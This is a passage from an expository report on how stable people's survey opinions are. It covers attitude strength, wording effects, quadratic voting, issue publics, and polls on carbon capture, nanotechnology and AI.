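Features of attitude strength can also depend on each other. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, 2020) uses a 1999 survey that asked Florida voters twice, about four months apart, whether they were "pro-choice" or "pro-life" on abortion. Of 418 people, 75 per cent gave the same answer both times and 10 per cent switched sides. The rest moved to or from "neutral" or "don't know".

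Each extra point of certainty on a five-point scale cut the odds of a changed answer by about 31 per cent among people with few mixed feelings, but made no reliable difference among people with many. Luttrell and colleagues note that someone can be certain that both sides have a point. A survey that measured only certainty would group that person with committed campaigners.

### Fast and confident answers

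People should be able to report an opinion quickly if they already have one. *Response Latency Versus Certainty as Indexes of the Strength of Voting Intentions* (Bassili, 1993) tested this by comparing how well answer speed and stated certainty predict whether people will vote as they said. The Vindicator's *Response time to opinion survey predicts what voter likely will do* quotes Bassili's estimate that each extra second of delay reduces the chance that they will do so by 8 per cent, and a five-second pause reduces it by 40 per cent. It also reports that delays are a better predictor than people's own statements about how strongly they feel.

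A fast answer can also mean that someone did not read the question. In Jenke and King's experiments with long tables about candidates, the people who answered within about two seconds were the least consistent. Speed is therefore a better sign of strength when the question is short and the subject familiar. Some people also answer everything slowly, so researchers need to compare the time each answer takes with that person's usual pace. Meyer and Schoen (2014) note that studies have measured speed in different ways, which makes their results harder to compare.

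Koriat and Adiv (2011), in *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*, asked 41 Israeli psychology students whether they were for or against a list of controversial issues such as the death penalty. The students went through the list seven times over two days and repeated their first answer 94 per cent of the time, on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 79 on issues where they never changed their answer and 57 on the others. When their answers varied, they took 2.29 seconds to give their more frequent answer and 3.49 seconds to give the less frequent one.

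Practice might explain some of this, because people may get faster and surer each time they repeat an answer. But even in the first round, students were more confident in the answers they went on to repeat often. They also gave those answers faster, though this difference was no longer statistically significant once Koriat and Adiv excluded the issues on which a student always gave the same answer.

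Koriat and Adiv can explain these results without assuming that the students had a stored opinion. Like Zaller and Feldman, they assume that people answer from a sample of considerations. In their model, a person draws at most seven, stopping early if three in a row agree. The more the considerations agree, the faster and more confident the answer. Someone whose considerations nearly all favour one side will rarely change their answer, even if they construct it afresh each time.

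A quick, confident answer may therefore show that a person's considerations are one-sided, but not whether the person had a ready-made opinion. An AI aggregator used only to find out where people stand could often ignore whether their opinions were ready-made, as long as their considerations last.

People may also construct their reports of attitude strength. Haddock and Rothman, in *Forming Judgement of Attitude Certainty, Intensity, and Importance*, asked people to think of either three arguments, which is easy, or seven, which is hard, for or against their own view of doctor-assisted suicide. People with moderate views rated those views as more important, intense and certain after thinking of three supporting arguments or trying to think of seven opposing ones. They seem to have judged the strength of their attitude partly by how easily the arguments came to mind.

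### Why strong attitudes don't prevent wording effects

If people with weak attitudes improvise their answers, small changes to a question should affect them most. Converse and many experienced pollsters expected this. Krosnick and Schuman tested it with 27 experiments in American telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. Interviewers gave random halves of each sample different versions of a question, then asked everyone how certain they were, how strongly they felt or how important the issue was to them.

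Changing the question had a larger effect on people with weaker attitudes in 15 of 31 comparisons and on people with stronger attitudes in the other 16. On average, the effect was 0.4 percentage points larger among people with stronger attitudes, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

In one experiment, researchers asked whether the United States should "allow" or "forbid" public speeches against democracy. Among people who were very certain of their view, 31 per cent would not allow the speeches but 14 per cent would forbid them. Among those who found the issue difficult, the figures were 43 and 25 per cent. The gap between the two wordings was almost the same in both groups.

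Adding a middle option was the only change that consistently affected weaker attitudes more than stronger ones. When interviewers offered "about the same as they are now" as an answer about penalties for marijuana, the share choosing it rose by 23 percentage points among people who did not feel strongly and by 10 points among those who did. Krosnick and Schuman think this is because people who care less tend to have moderate views. Excluding the three middle-option experiments, only 12 of 28 comparisons went in the expected direction.

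They considered several explanations for the overall result:

- The questions about strength may have been unreliable. That should have produced weak effects in a consistent direction, not effects that went both ways, and the same questions worked in the middle-option experiments.
- The wording may have changed how strong people said their attitudes were. In 28 of 32 comparisons, reported strength did not differ significantly between versions. In one panel, adding a counterargument to a question about trade unions shifted answers by 8.5 points among people who had reported strong feelings months earlier, and by 7.6 points among the rest.
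- People who don't care at all may ignore the details of a question, leaving those with middling attitudes the most affected. Krosnick and Schuman found no reliable sign of this in the experiments that divided people into more than two groups.

They concluded that they had probably misunderstood why wording affects answers. "Forbid" may simply sound harsher than "not allow", even to someone with a settled view about free speech. In another experiment, people were more willing to let Japan restrict American imports if interviewers had first asked whether America should restrict Japanese ones. A person with firm views on trade could still see the need to be fair. If this explanation is right, a wording effect does not prove that the people it influenced had no attitude.

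Better measures of strength might still reveal a difference. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, found that earlier questions influenced people with weak attitudes more, but only when strength was measured with several items instead of one. Even then, in an experiment covering two issues, the difference was significant for only one. Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, tried answer speed, extremity and combined measures, and found that different features mattered for different effects, but no feature or combination reliably predicted who would be affected.

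Ambivalence may explain part of the puzzle. In the 1989 experiment by Tourangeau, Rasinski and colleagues, earlier questions mainly affected people who considered an issue important and had mixed feelings about it. A survey that measured strength only by importance would count those people as "strong" and could hide a real difference. This explanation is less convincing for Krosnick and Schuman's certainty questions, because some of them asked people whether they found the issue difficult.

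### Making people spend a budget

On an ordinary questionnaire, people can rate every issue as extremely important. Quadratic voting prevents this by giving each person a fixed number of credits to use on votes for or against several policies. The number of credits used on a policy is the square of the number of votes, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9.

Suppose a woman has 14 credits for three policies. She cares three times as much about gun control as about paid parental leave, and twice as much about the minimum wage as about leave. If every vote has the same influence, her best choice is to buy three votes on gun control, two on the minimum wage and one on leave:

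3² + 2² + 1² = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14

A fourth vote on gun control would cost 7 more credits, but giving up all her other votes would free only 5. The rising price leads her to buy votes in proportion to how much she cares about each policy. If every vote cost one credit, she would do best to put all 14 on gun control, and researchers would learn nothing from her votes about her views on the other two policies.

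*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) compared this method with ordinary questions in a survey of 3,551 Americans. One random group rated how strongly they favoured or opposed ten policies. A second group also rated each policy's importance to them, and a third had 100 credits to spend on the policies. Everyone then decided whether to give part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group campaigning on guns or immigration. Four months later, some could write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage, or reduce a payment to someone whose political donations they disliked.

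Votes predicted donations significantly better than ordinary ratings. The difference in donations between people at opposite ends of the gun control scale was 0.59 standard deviations larger with votes than with ratings. For the later tasks, the estimated effects were at least twice as large with votes as with ratings, though less precise because fewer people took part. Adding the importance question to the ratings raised those estimates by at most half, and its advantage over ratings alone was not statistically significant on any task.

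Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) found that quadratic surveys matched people's donation choices better than ordinary scales did, and that medium and large budgets worked better than small ones.

Some of the advantage may arise because Cavaillé and colleagues compared the scales by the difference in behaviour between the two ends of each one. Few people buy seven votes on one policy, so the ends of the voting scale contain only people with unusually intense preferences, while many people choose the ends of an ordinary scale. The difference could be larger for the voting scale even if both methods ranked people equally well. But a method that picks out the few people most likely to act is still useful.

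The method has other drawbacks. Cavaillé and colleagues lost 10 per cent of the data from people who used credits, compared with 4 per cent from the others, and a tight budget may force people to cut votes at random. Votes also depend on which other policies are on the list. Someone who cares deeply about all ten policies and someone who cares mildly about them could each buy three votes on every one, so votes are better for measuring one person's priorities than for comparing how much different people care. These studies tested whether votes predict action but did not test whether opinions last.

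### Sorting one person's opinions

Attitude strength is useful for comparing groups but much less reliable for judging whether a single answer reflects a settled opinion. Suppose that half of all opinions are stable and that people call half of them important. If importance and stability correlate at 0.42, as in Conner and colleagues' study, 71 per cent of the important opinions will be stable, but so will 29 per cent of the unimportant ones. Sorting opinions by importance would then misclassify 29 in 100, compared with 50 in 100 for a coin toss. Answer speed has a similar limit. Of the 40 students for whom Koriat and Adiv could compare the speed of usual and rarer answers, 11 were not faster when giving their usual answer.

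Several measures of attitude strength together should identify settled opinions better than one, but they cannot establish that a given person's opinion on an issue is settled. Researchers would need to ask the person again, preferably in different words. An AI aggregator could use attitude strength to set the confidence of its estimate of someone's opinion, but discarding every weak opinion would also remove some lasting ones. For example, a person may mildly prefer cheaper parking for 20 years without ever writing to a politician about it.

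## Issue publics and the uneven spread of stable opinions

Most people have a few strong attitudes and many weak ones. Converse suggested in 1964 that if people feel strongly about different issues, an electorate could contain settled opinions on every issue even though hardly any citizen has them on all issues. He called the people with settled opinions on an issue its issue public, and thought the electorate consisted of many such groups rather than one informed class and an ignorant remainder.

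### Converse's map

Converse used the Michigan panel to sketch the issue publics for all eight policies. None included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest, for power and housing, included under 20 per cent. Issues with more stable answers tended to have larger publics.

Converse considered whether issue publics might be nested, so that anyone in a small one would almost certainly be in the larger ones too. They were far from nested, because different issues interested different people.

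However, the number of people who belonged to all eight issue publics was more than five times what chance would predict, and so was the number who belonged to none. Converse gave few details of the groups' sizes, but if each included 35 per cent of the electorate, chance would put about 0.02 per cent of people in all eight (0.35⁸) and 3.2 per cent in none (0.65⁸). Five times those figures is 0.1 per cent and 16 per cent, so almost nobody would have settled opinions on all eight issues, while about one person in six would have none on any of them. Some of those without settled opinions may have cared about another issue that the interviewers did not raise.

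Opinions on two issues were much more closely correlated among people who belonged to both issue publics than in the public as a whole, and the pattern looked more like that of political elites. Converse warned that these correlations, taken together, do not describe any actual group, because each one is based on a different set of people.

They may also be weaker evidence about membership than they seem, because selecting people with consistent answers removes random error, whatever its cause. In the earlier error model, everyone has a fixed view and misreports it 22.6 per cent of the time. If views on two issues correlate at 0.50, the answers will correlate at only 0.15 in the whole sample, but at 0.45 among people who gave the same answer three times on both issues. The consistent group would look more coherent even though everyone had equally firm opinions.

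Veerman (1981), in *Belief Publics or Elites?*, offered another reason why a whole population can look less coherent than its members. If two beliefs are positively correlated among some people and negatively correlated among others, the correlations cancel out when the groups are combined. Veerman tested this using 1,302 Danes' responses to 32 political statements in 1971. People with strong views in any two of six policy areas had more coherent opinions than the sample as a whole. These overlapping groups covered 47 per cent of the sample, too many to be a small elite.

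Veerman then divided one group of 128 people into subgroups of 85 and 43, and found sizeable correlations in opposite directions. The result for the smaller subgroup is weak evidence, because with only 43 people, correlations between unrelated answers average about 0.12 in absolute value by chance.

### Does importance affect the vote?

Later researchers mostly identified issue publics by asking people how important an issue was to them personally. Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, reported that people think more often about policies that are important to them, see the candidates as further apart on those policies, and hold opinions on them that last and resist change. He concluded that most Americans belong to very few issue publics. Which ones they belong to depends on their self-interest, the social groups they identify with, and their values.

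*Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* (Barber and Pope, 2023) used a two-wave panel and found that cues from party leaders are less likely to change people's positions on issues they consider important. Some of the stability that Freeder and colleagues attributed to following a party may therefore come from people who would not have followed their party if it had changed its position.

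If issue publics matter in elections, people should also give more weight to the issues they consider important when they vote. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, tried new survey questions about importance from 1979 and 1980 and found no sign that people did so. Krosnick (1988) found some support for the idea. Importance significantly strengthened the link between policy views and votes in 8 of 13 cases, but in only 2 after he accounted for party and ideology.

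Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, brought together 48 such tests from American election surveys between 1980 and 2008. For each issue they calculated how much closer a voter was to one candidate than to the other:

|voter − Democrat| − |voter − Republican|

On a seven-point scale, a voter at 2 is one point from a Democrat at 3 and four points from a Republican at 6. The voter's score is 1 − 4, or −3, so they should lean towards the Democrat. Leeper and Robison used the whole sample's average placement of each candidate, so that voters could not make a favourite seem closer by imagining that the candidate agreed with them.

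Only 8 of the 48 tests showed a significantly greater effect of this distance on the vote among people who considered the issue important. On average, the effect was about 5 percentage points larger among people who rated the issue above the median for importance. Leeper and Robison concluded that importance has a small and highly variable influence. But 36 of the 48 estimates were in the predicted direction, compared with an expected 24 if importance made no difference. Because the same people often contributed to several tests, this is weaker evidence than 48 independent results would be, but it suggests a small real effect that most of the surveys could not detect.

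In real elections, people may also adopt the policies of a candidate they already like. Leeper and Robison avoided this problem in a December 2016 experiment by asking 743 Americans to choose one candidate from each of five pairs of invented presidential candidates, whose positions on five issues were randomly assigned. The participants had given their own positions and rated each issue's importance about a week earlier. On immigration, carbon trading and a Pacific trade agreement, the importance ratings made almost no difference to how much being closer to a candidate affected people's choices. On taxing the rich, being closer to a candidate raised the chance of choosing that candidate by 9 percentage points among people who rated the issue least important and by 25 among those who rated it most important. On sending troops to fight the Islamic State group, the effect fell from 28 points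 to 5 as importance rose. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the margins of error were wide enough to hide a fairly large effect in either direction.

### Letting people name the issue

Ryan and Ehlinger (2023), in *Issue Publics*, argue that earlier studies looked for issue publics in the wrong way, by giving everyone the same list of issues. They instead let people name an issue they cared about, and tested whether hypothetical candidates' positions on it affected which candidate people chose. They found that issue publics exist, but are smaller and more specialised than researchers had assumed.

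If they are right, we should expect results about as weak as Leeper and Robison's. Suppose 3 per cent of voters care so much about a trade agreement that a candidate's position on it changes their chance of supporting that candidate by 40 percentage points, and everyone else ignores it. If 33 per cent of voters rate the agreement as important, including all of those who really care, the average effect among that 33 per cent will be only 3.6 points (40 × 3/33). The issue could therefore look trivial in a survey even if it could decide a close election.

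In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) used a language model to build a survey around each person's own issue. Participants wrote a sentence about an issue they cared deeply about and where they stood on it. OpenAI's GPT-3 condensed the sentence into a statement, and participants rated how strongly they agreed with it. They also chose a "peripheral" issue from a list of ten, one that they followed but had no strong opinion on. In one experiment, 1,591 people took part in the first interview and 1,313 returned about a week later.

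| | Core issue | Peripheral issue |
|---|---|---|
| Average certainty, from 0 to 100 | 96 | 65 |
| Had held the opinion for more than four years | 76% | 41% |
| Had formed the opinion during the survey | 2% | 16% |
| Had not discussed the issue in the past six months | 37% | 76% |
| Reported the same strength of opinion in both interviews | 81% | 44% |

The 16 per cent figure is unusual evidence of constructed opinions because it comes from people's own accounts. It may be too low, since people may not notice that they are forming an opinion or may not want to admit it.

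Some of the difference in stability comes from the rating scale. Most people gave their core opinion the highest rating, so that rating could only stay the same or fall. Among people who gave the highest rating in the first interview, 87 per cent did so again for the core issue and 62 per cent for the peripheral one, a gap of 25 percentage points instead of 37. People also gave the second rating after reading arguments about the issue, which may have unsettled the weaker opinions more. Because the researchers asked for one strong opinion and one weak one, the results show how much one person's opinions can differ, but not how many of each kind people have.

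Even core opinions that were stable from week to week could change in response to a good argument. In another experiment, a passionate but civil argument against a person's position reduced their agreement with it by about half a point on the seven-point scale. Hostile arguments that attacked what the person had written had the opposite effect, and people became more willing to defend their position and make sacrifices for it.

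### How the measure changes the size

When people rate issues on a scale, the size of an issue public depends heavily on which ratings count as membership. In Leeper and Robison's experiment, average importance ranged from 2.97 for the trade agreement to 3.48 for taxing the rich, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, we can estimate how many people each cut-off would include:

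| Lowest rating that counts | Trade agreement | Taxing the rich | Memberships per person, out of five issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Moderately" important | 66% | 78% | 3.7 |
| "Very" important | 33% | 49% | 2.2 |
| "Extremely" important | 10% | 21% | 0.8 |

The middle cut-off would put a third of the sample in an issue public for a trade agreement that Congress was unlikely to ratify. The importance ratings were also easy to influence. Leeper and Robison told some people that the agreement was probably not relevant to them. Those people rated it as less important than others did, although their opinions of it did not differ significantly from other people's. In the 2008 election survey, changing the answer options significantly increased the number of people who gave some issues a low rating. Leeper and Robison acknowledge that answers about importance may themselves be nonattitudes.

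Open questions produce much smaller groups. The core issues in Velez and Liu's experiments covered 66 topics, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of the answers. *Municipal Issue Publics*, by Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux, used a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 Canadians to look for issue publics in local politics, where researchers had rarely looked for them. In the survey, 45 per cent of respondents named a municipal issue they cared deeply about, and the researchers sorted the answers into 32 issue publics, including housing, policing and snow removal. If each person belonged to only one, the average issue public would contain about 1.4 per cent of respondents.

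But open questions have a bias of their own. Someone allowed to name only one issue cannot show that she cares just as much about two others, so the groups will be small even if many people have several strong opinions. Her answer may also be whatever came to mind. In Washington University's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, the most common answer to a question about the most important problem facing the country was "inflation", at 6.1 to 7.5 per cent, while immigration, crime, health care and climate change each drew only 1 to 3 per cent. The analysis attributes this spread to the ideas people had in mind at the time, as Zaller's theory would predict. The question is also about the country, and a person may think inflation is the nation's worst problem but care most about a local school.

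Rating scales therefore probably overstate the size of issue publics, while single open questions probably understate it. Leeper and Robison suggest combining the two by letting people list several issues and then rate each one. Interviewing the same people again would show whether they name the same issues and take the same sides.

### Whose answers should count?

An ordinary poll gives everyone's answer the same weight. On most issues, it therefore combines answers from a small group with settled opinions and a much larger group, many of whom make up their answers on the spot. Converse thought that people outside an issue public "should be set aside" when researchers study that issue, because only members of the issue public write letters to newspapers or change their votes over it.

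There is also a democratic argument for giving weight to issue publics. A government that follows a majority of improvised survey answers may adopt a policy that few people wanted before the survey and few will defend afterwards. Members of an issue public are more likely to hold opinions that last and that are their own. Zaller came to see issue publics as one of the main omissions from his 1992 book, because political leaders can't easily shape their opinions.

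Counting only the issue public would make survey results more stable, but it would also change them, because its members differ from other people. Some people belong to an issue public out of self-interest, so the one for farm subsidies is likely to include many farmers and few of the taxpayers who each contribute a small amount. Vanhooren and colleagues found that members of municipal issue publics differed from other residents in demographics and policy attitudes.

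People may also lack an opinion because nobody has tried to inform or persuade them. Pottle argues in *Epistemic Injustice and the Electoral Connection* that politicians design their messages for electorally valuable groups, so the arguments in circulation mostly reflect those groups' perspectives. Giving these groups more weight because their opinions are firmer would add to their advantage.

Membership can also change quickly. *The Development of an Issue Public* examines Taylor Swift fans who tried to buy concert tickets in November 2022, when website errors left some without tickets more or less at random. The fans who missed out came to differ from the others, lastingly, in their attitudes and behaviour towards the politics of ticket sales. A survey taken a month earlier and limited to people who already cared about ticketing would have excluded most of these fans, even though ticketing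 policy would affect them.

American primary elections give engaged citizens extra influence. Burden and Kim note that researchers have found little evidence that primary voters are more polarised than people in the same party who vote only in general elections. In national surveys, however, they find that primary voters put more weight on issues when making political judgements. Politicians may therefore have to pay more attention to primary voters' policy demands even if the two groups hold similar positions.

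Anyone who counts only the issue public must decide who belongs to it, and that decision can determine the result. Suppose that 10 per cent of people consider a policy extremely important and only 30 per cent of them support it. Another 23 per cent consider it very important, and 65 per cent of them support it. Support within the issue public is 30 per cent if it includes only the first group but 54 per cent if it includes both.

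An AI aggregator could avoid an all-or-nothing rule by recording how much each person cares, or by using quadratic voting. It could also ask people to name their own issues, as Velez and Liu did, and rely on their stated opinions mainly for those. But it would still need a way to handle the issues that a person never mentions. More than half of the Canadians in the 2025 survey did not name a municipal issue they cared deeply about, but their councils still have to make decisions about services such as snow clearing.

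## Opinions on unfamiliar technologies

A new technology has almost no issue public at first, because few people have heard of it. Early polls about it therefore show how people answer when they know very little. Because the technology exists, unlike an invented law, researchers can also give people accurate information about it and see whether their answers change.

### Carbon capture and storage

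Carbon capture and storage means collecting carbon dioxide from power stations and fuel plants and burying it so that it does not warm the climate. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen (2006), in *Public perceptions and preferences*, surveyed the Dutch public about six versions of it in late 2004. One group of 327 people saw only a short label for each version and could grade the version from 1 to 10, as Dutch schools do, or answer "no opinion".

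Depending on the version of the technology, between 40 and 56 per cent of all respondents said they had never heard of it but still graded it. The least familiar version extracts methane from coal beds by pumping in captured carbon dioxide. Of the 299 people who had not heard of it, 183 graded it.

Within 12 minutes, the same people graded the technologies again, with two sentences of information about each. A separate group of 995 people received much more information, including 8 to 12 consequences of each version. Experts from universities, ministries, industry and an environmental organisation had helped to compile these consequences, and a second panel had checked them. This group rated every consequence from −9 to +9 before grading the technology as a whole. For gas fuel cells, they rated the cut in greenhouse emissions +6.5 on average and the higher energy prices −3.9.

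| Technology | Had never heard of it | First grade, label only | Second grade, two sentences added | Correlation between the two | Grade after expert information (other people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power stations | 68% | 5.72 | 6.22 | 0.36 | 6.23 |
| Gas fuel cells | 65% | 6.08 | 6.38 | 0.35 | 6.51 |
| Hydrogen from coal | 82% | 5.83 | 6.37 | 0.48 | 6.27 |
| Hydrogen from gas, in large plants | 71% | 6.23 | 6.50 | 0.34 | 6.35 |
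| Methane from coal beds | 91% | 5.61 | 6.45 | 0.39 | 5.94 |
| Hydrogen from gas, for vehicles | 72% | 6.11 | 6.22 | 0.32 | 6.46 |

The correlations after 12 minutes are about as low as those in the Michigan panel after two years. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen write that the first grade explained only 9 per cent of the variance in the second, and call such grades "totally worthless" for predicting future opinion. Their correlations imply 10 to 23 per cent, which is still very little.

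It is less clear that ignorance caused the instability. The added sentences gave people a reason to change their grades, and the correlations combine people who had heard of a technology with people who had not. The two least familiar technologies had the highest correlations. A year later, 300 other people graded the technologies twice, about nine minutes apart, with only an annoying unrelated task in between. That could have been a cleaner test, but the researchers compared only the averages, which moved by 0.16 at most. Four of the six averages fell, and the researchers suggested that the task had put people in a bad mood, but they had no comparison group with a pleasant task.

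Expert information raised the average grades by between 0.12 and 0.51. Two-sentence descriptions raised them about as much, with an average across the six technologies of 6.36, compared with 6.29 for the full information and 5.93 for labels only. People graded methane from coal beds noticeably higher after the short description than after the full information. The second round of grading came after an introduction about how useful the technologies were, and people could no longer answer "no opinion", so either change may have helped raise the grades.

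Although the averages differed little, 77 per cent of the informed group reported a substantial or large change in their opinion of carbon capture. Many of these changes may have cancelled out, or people may have described forming a first opinion as changing one. Their grades were only moderately related to their ratings of the consequences. The researchers thought the list might have omitted arguments that mattered to people, or that some people had still not made up their minds.

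The grades from people who saw only labels showed some consistency. On average, these people graded all three gas options above all three coal options, and the second sample did the same a year later. Most of them had never heard of these technologies but had heard of coal, which may explain the pattern.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology means making things at the scale of atoms and molecules. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues asked about 1,850 Americans in December 2006 whether its benefits would outweigh its risks. Of the roughly 1,500 who received only a neutral, two-sentence description of nanotechnology, 81 per cent had heard little or nothing about it, but 89 per cent took a position. An earlier survey by Peter Hart's polling firm had asked a similar question without the description, and 47 per cent were unsure. Kahan and colleagues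 think the description explains most of the difference. If so, it led about a third of the public to give an opinion when they would otherwise have said they were unsure.

The best predictor of people's positions on nanotechnology was whether it made them feel good or bad. Adding this feeling to a statistical model raised the share of variation explained from 18 to 29 per cent. But someone who reports a bad feeling about nanotechnology and then judges it too risky may be giving the same answer twice. Concern about nuclear power and global warming is a better test of where the opinion came from, because it was measured with questions that do not mention nanotechnology. This concern also predicted people's positions, but on its own it explained only about 1 per cent of the variation.

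The other 350 or so people first read one paragraph about possible benefits, such as new medical treatments, and another about possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. On a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks), their average was 2.65, virtually the same as the first group's 2.66. But the information seemed to move people with different values in opposite directions. The researchers had measured whether people preferred a society with fixed ranks or an equal one, and whether they thought individuals or the community should be responsible for people's needs. Among those who favoured rank and individual responsibility, the average was 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it. Among those who favoured equality and community responsibility, it was 2.73 without the information and 2.57 with it.

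This is moderate evidence of polarisation. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the final gap was only 0.24 points, and the informed group had about 90 people of each type, assuming the four types were equal in size. The divergence between people who favoured rank and those who favoured equality was borderline significant.

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan et al., 2009) reports the experiment, which tested the "familiarity hypothesis" that support grows as people learn more. People who had already heard a lot about nanotechnology saw far more benefit in it than those who had heard little or nothing, with averages of 3.33 and 2.51. But giving the second group information left their average almost unchanged, at 2.50. The researchers concluded that people who are inclined to like nanotechnology probably seek out information about it. The information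 was only two paragraphs long, so familiarity gained over years of reading could still have some effect. *'I reject your reality and substitute my own!'* (Brunsting, de Best-Waldhober and Terwel, 2013) also argues that knowing more about carbon storage hardly improves people's attitudes to it.

In 2011 the political scientists James Druckman and Toby Bolsen reported experiments on genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, a product of nanotechnology. Adding scientific facts to an argument did little to make it more persuasive. Once people had formed an opinion, they judged new facts by how well those facts fitted it. A first answer based on almost nothing can therefore become a firm attitude. A pollster who interviewed the person a year later would find a stable opinion supported by reasons, and could not tell that it began as a guess.

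### Borrowed answers

In both cases, people seem to have based their answers on views they already held about something else. Someone might be wary of nanotechnology because they distrust industry, or favour it because they trust scientists. People can also rely on a familiar analogy, such as thinking of nanoparticles as a kind of asbestos. This is Fischhoff's idea of deriving a specific value from basic ones, applied to something the person has only just encountered.

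Answers about a technology can be stable even when they come from a general disposition, because the disposition lasts. Suppose a share *g* of the variance in answers comes from general dispositions, a share *s* comes from lasting views of the technology itself, and the rest is noise. The correlation between answers in two interviews is then *g* + *s*, which does not show how much of the stability comes from views of the technology.

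Asking about two technologies would help separate people's general dispositions from their specific views. If answers about both technologies draw equally on the same dispositions, and people's specific views of the two are unrelated, the first answer about one technology should correlate with the second answer about the other at *g*, the share of variance in answers that dispositions explain. An AI aggregator with perfect information about people's dispositions, but none about their specific views, could predict their answers with a correlation of √*g*.

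| | Mostly borrowed (*g* = 0.45, *s* = 0.15) | Mostly specific (*g* = 0.10, *s* = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Same technology, two interviews | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One technology, then the other | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Prediction from dispositions alone | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The aggregator predicts answers better when people have much less of a view on the technology itself. Good predictions from party, age or trust in science are therefore a reason to suspect that people are borrowing their answers from a general attitude, *g*. The Dutch respondents graded six technologies twice, which is enough data for this kind of test, but the published correlations only compare the first and second grades for the same technology. The test would also count habits such as giving everything a high grade as part of *g*.

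It is often reasonable for people to judge an unfamiliar technology by views they already hold. Someone who thinks companies should prove new chemicals safe before selling them has a good reason to be cautious about nanoparticles, and might well still be cautious after a month of study. This fails when the person misunderstands the technology, as people misunderstood an unfamiliar law when they guessed what it was about.

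### Artificial intelligence

Americans have heard much more about AI than they had about nanotechnology in 2006. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 96 per cent had heard at least a little about AI by February 2026. The share who had heard a lot rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 48 per cent.

If people have real views of AI, polls that ask similar questions should give similar results. In a June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited or more concerned. Gallup (2026) asked whether AI does more harm than good, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years.

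| Poll | Favourable | Unfavourable | Equal | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 9% | 52% | 37% | 1% |
| Gallup | At most 9% | 39% | 52% | Not given |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 18% | 39% | 35% | 8% |

In all three polls, unfavourable answers outnumbered favourable ones by at least two to one. But the polls show different trends. The share who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited rose from 38 to 52 per cent between December 2022 and August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The overall lean towards unfavourable answers looks dependable, but a change of several points in one poll may depend on the question asked.

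The Annenberg survey is also a panel, which interviewed 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Their answers about AI's impact on the country correlated at 0.64 between the two interviews, well above the Dutch correlations after 12 minutes. The answers were about as steady as people's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month (0.66), though some people's use must really have changed. The 0.64 leaves out about 12 per cent of the panel, apparently because they had no opinion in at least one interview, and these are the people most likely to lack an attitude.

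The correlation does not show how much of this steadiness is borrowed from broader attitudes. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concerns about AI were related to their general trust in science and to whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found in a 2023 German survey that optimism about technology shaped people's perceptions of AI, while political orientation and age influenced their views on regulating it. These results are consistent with people borrowing their opinions of AI from broader attitudes, but also with people having thought carefully about AI in light of their values.

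### What using a chatbot adds

Hardly anyone had knowingly used a nanomaterial in 2006, and people cannot try out underground carbon storage themselves. By contrast, 79 per cent of people in the summer Annenberg survey had used AI in the past month. People who use a chatbot can find out whether it helps them, so they can base an opinion on experience as well as on a general disposition.

| June–July 2026 | Had not used AI in the past month | Had used it many times or almost daily |
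|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive impact on the country | 9% | 29% |
| Expect a positive impact on education and skills | 14% | 44% |
| Expect a negative impact on jobs | 58% | 57% |
| Expect a negative impact on privacy | 68% | 69% |
| Think government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% |

Frequent users were much more hopeful about AI's effect on education, which they may have seen for themselves. They were no less worried about jobs and privacy, perhaps because people learn little about either from a useful conversation with a chatbot. Their views on policy differed only slightly from those of non-users. As with nanotechnology, people who already liked AI may have been more willing to use it. Interviewing the same people before and after they start using AI would help to separate these explanations, but the published figures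 only group people by how much they were using it at the time.

Experience can also give people views about how a chatbot should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 written answers to this question from PRISM, the dataset that also contains inconsistent ratings of AI replies. Forty-nine per cent of people asked for truthfulness, the only value requested by more than a quarter, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, others expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to express unpopular views.

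Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat these answers as "top of mind" preferences because they averaged only about 40 words. The low percentages may therefore understate how many people would want a particular quality if asked about it. The figures also depend on interpretation, since two coders agreed only moderately on the same answers. Still, people asked for things that a general feeling about technology would not explain, such as one style of behaviour by default and another on request.

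### Worry about AI and views on AI policy

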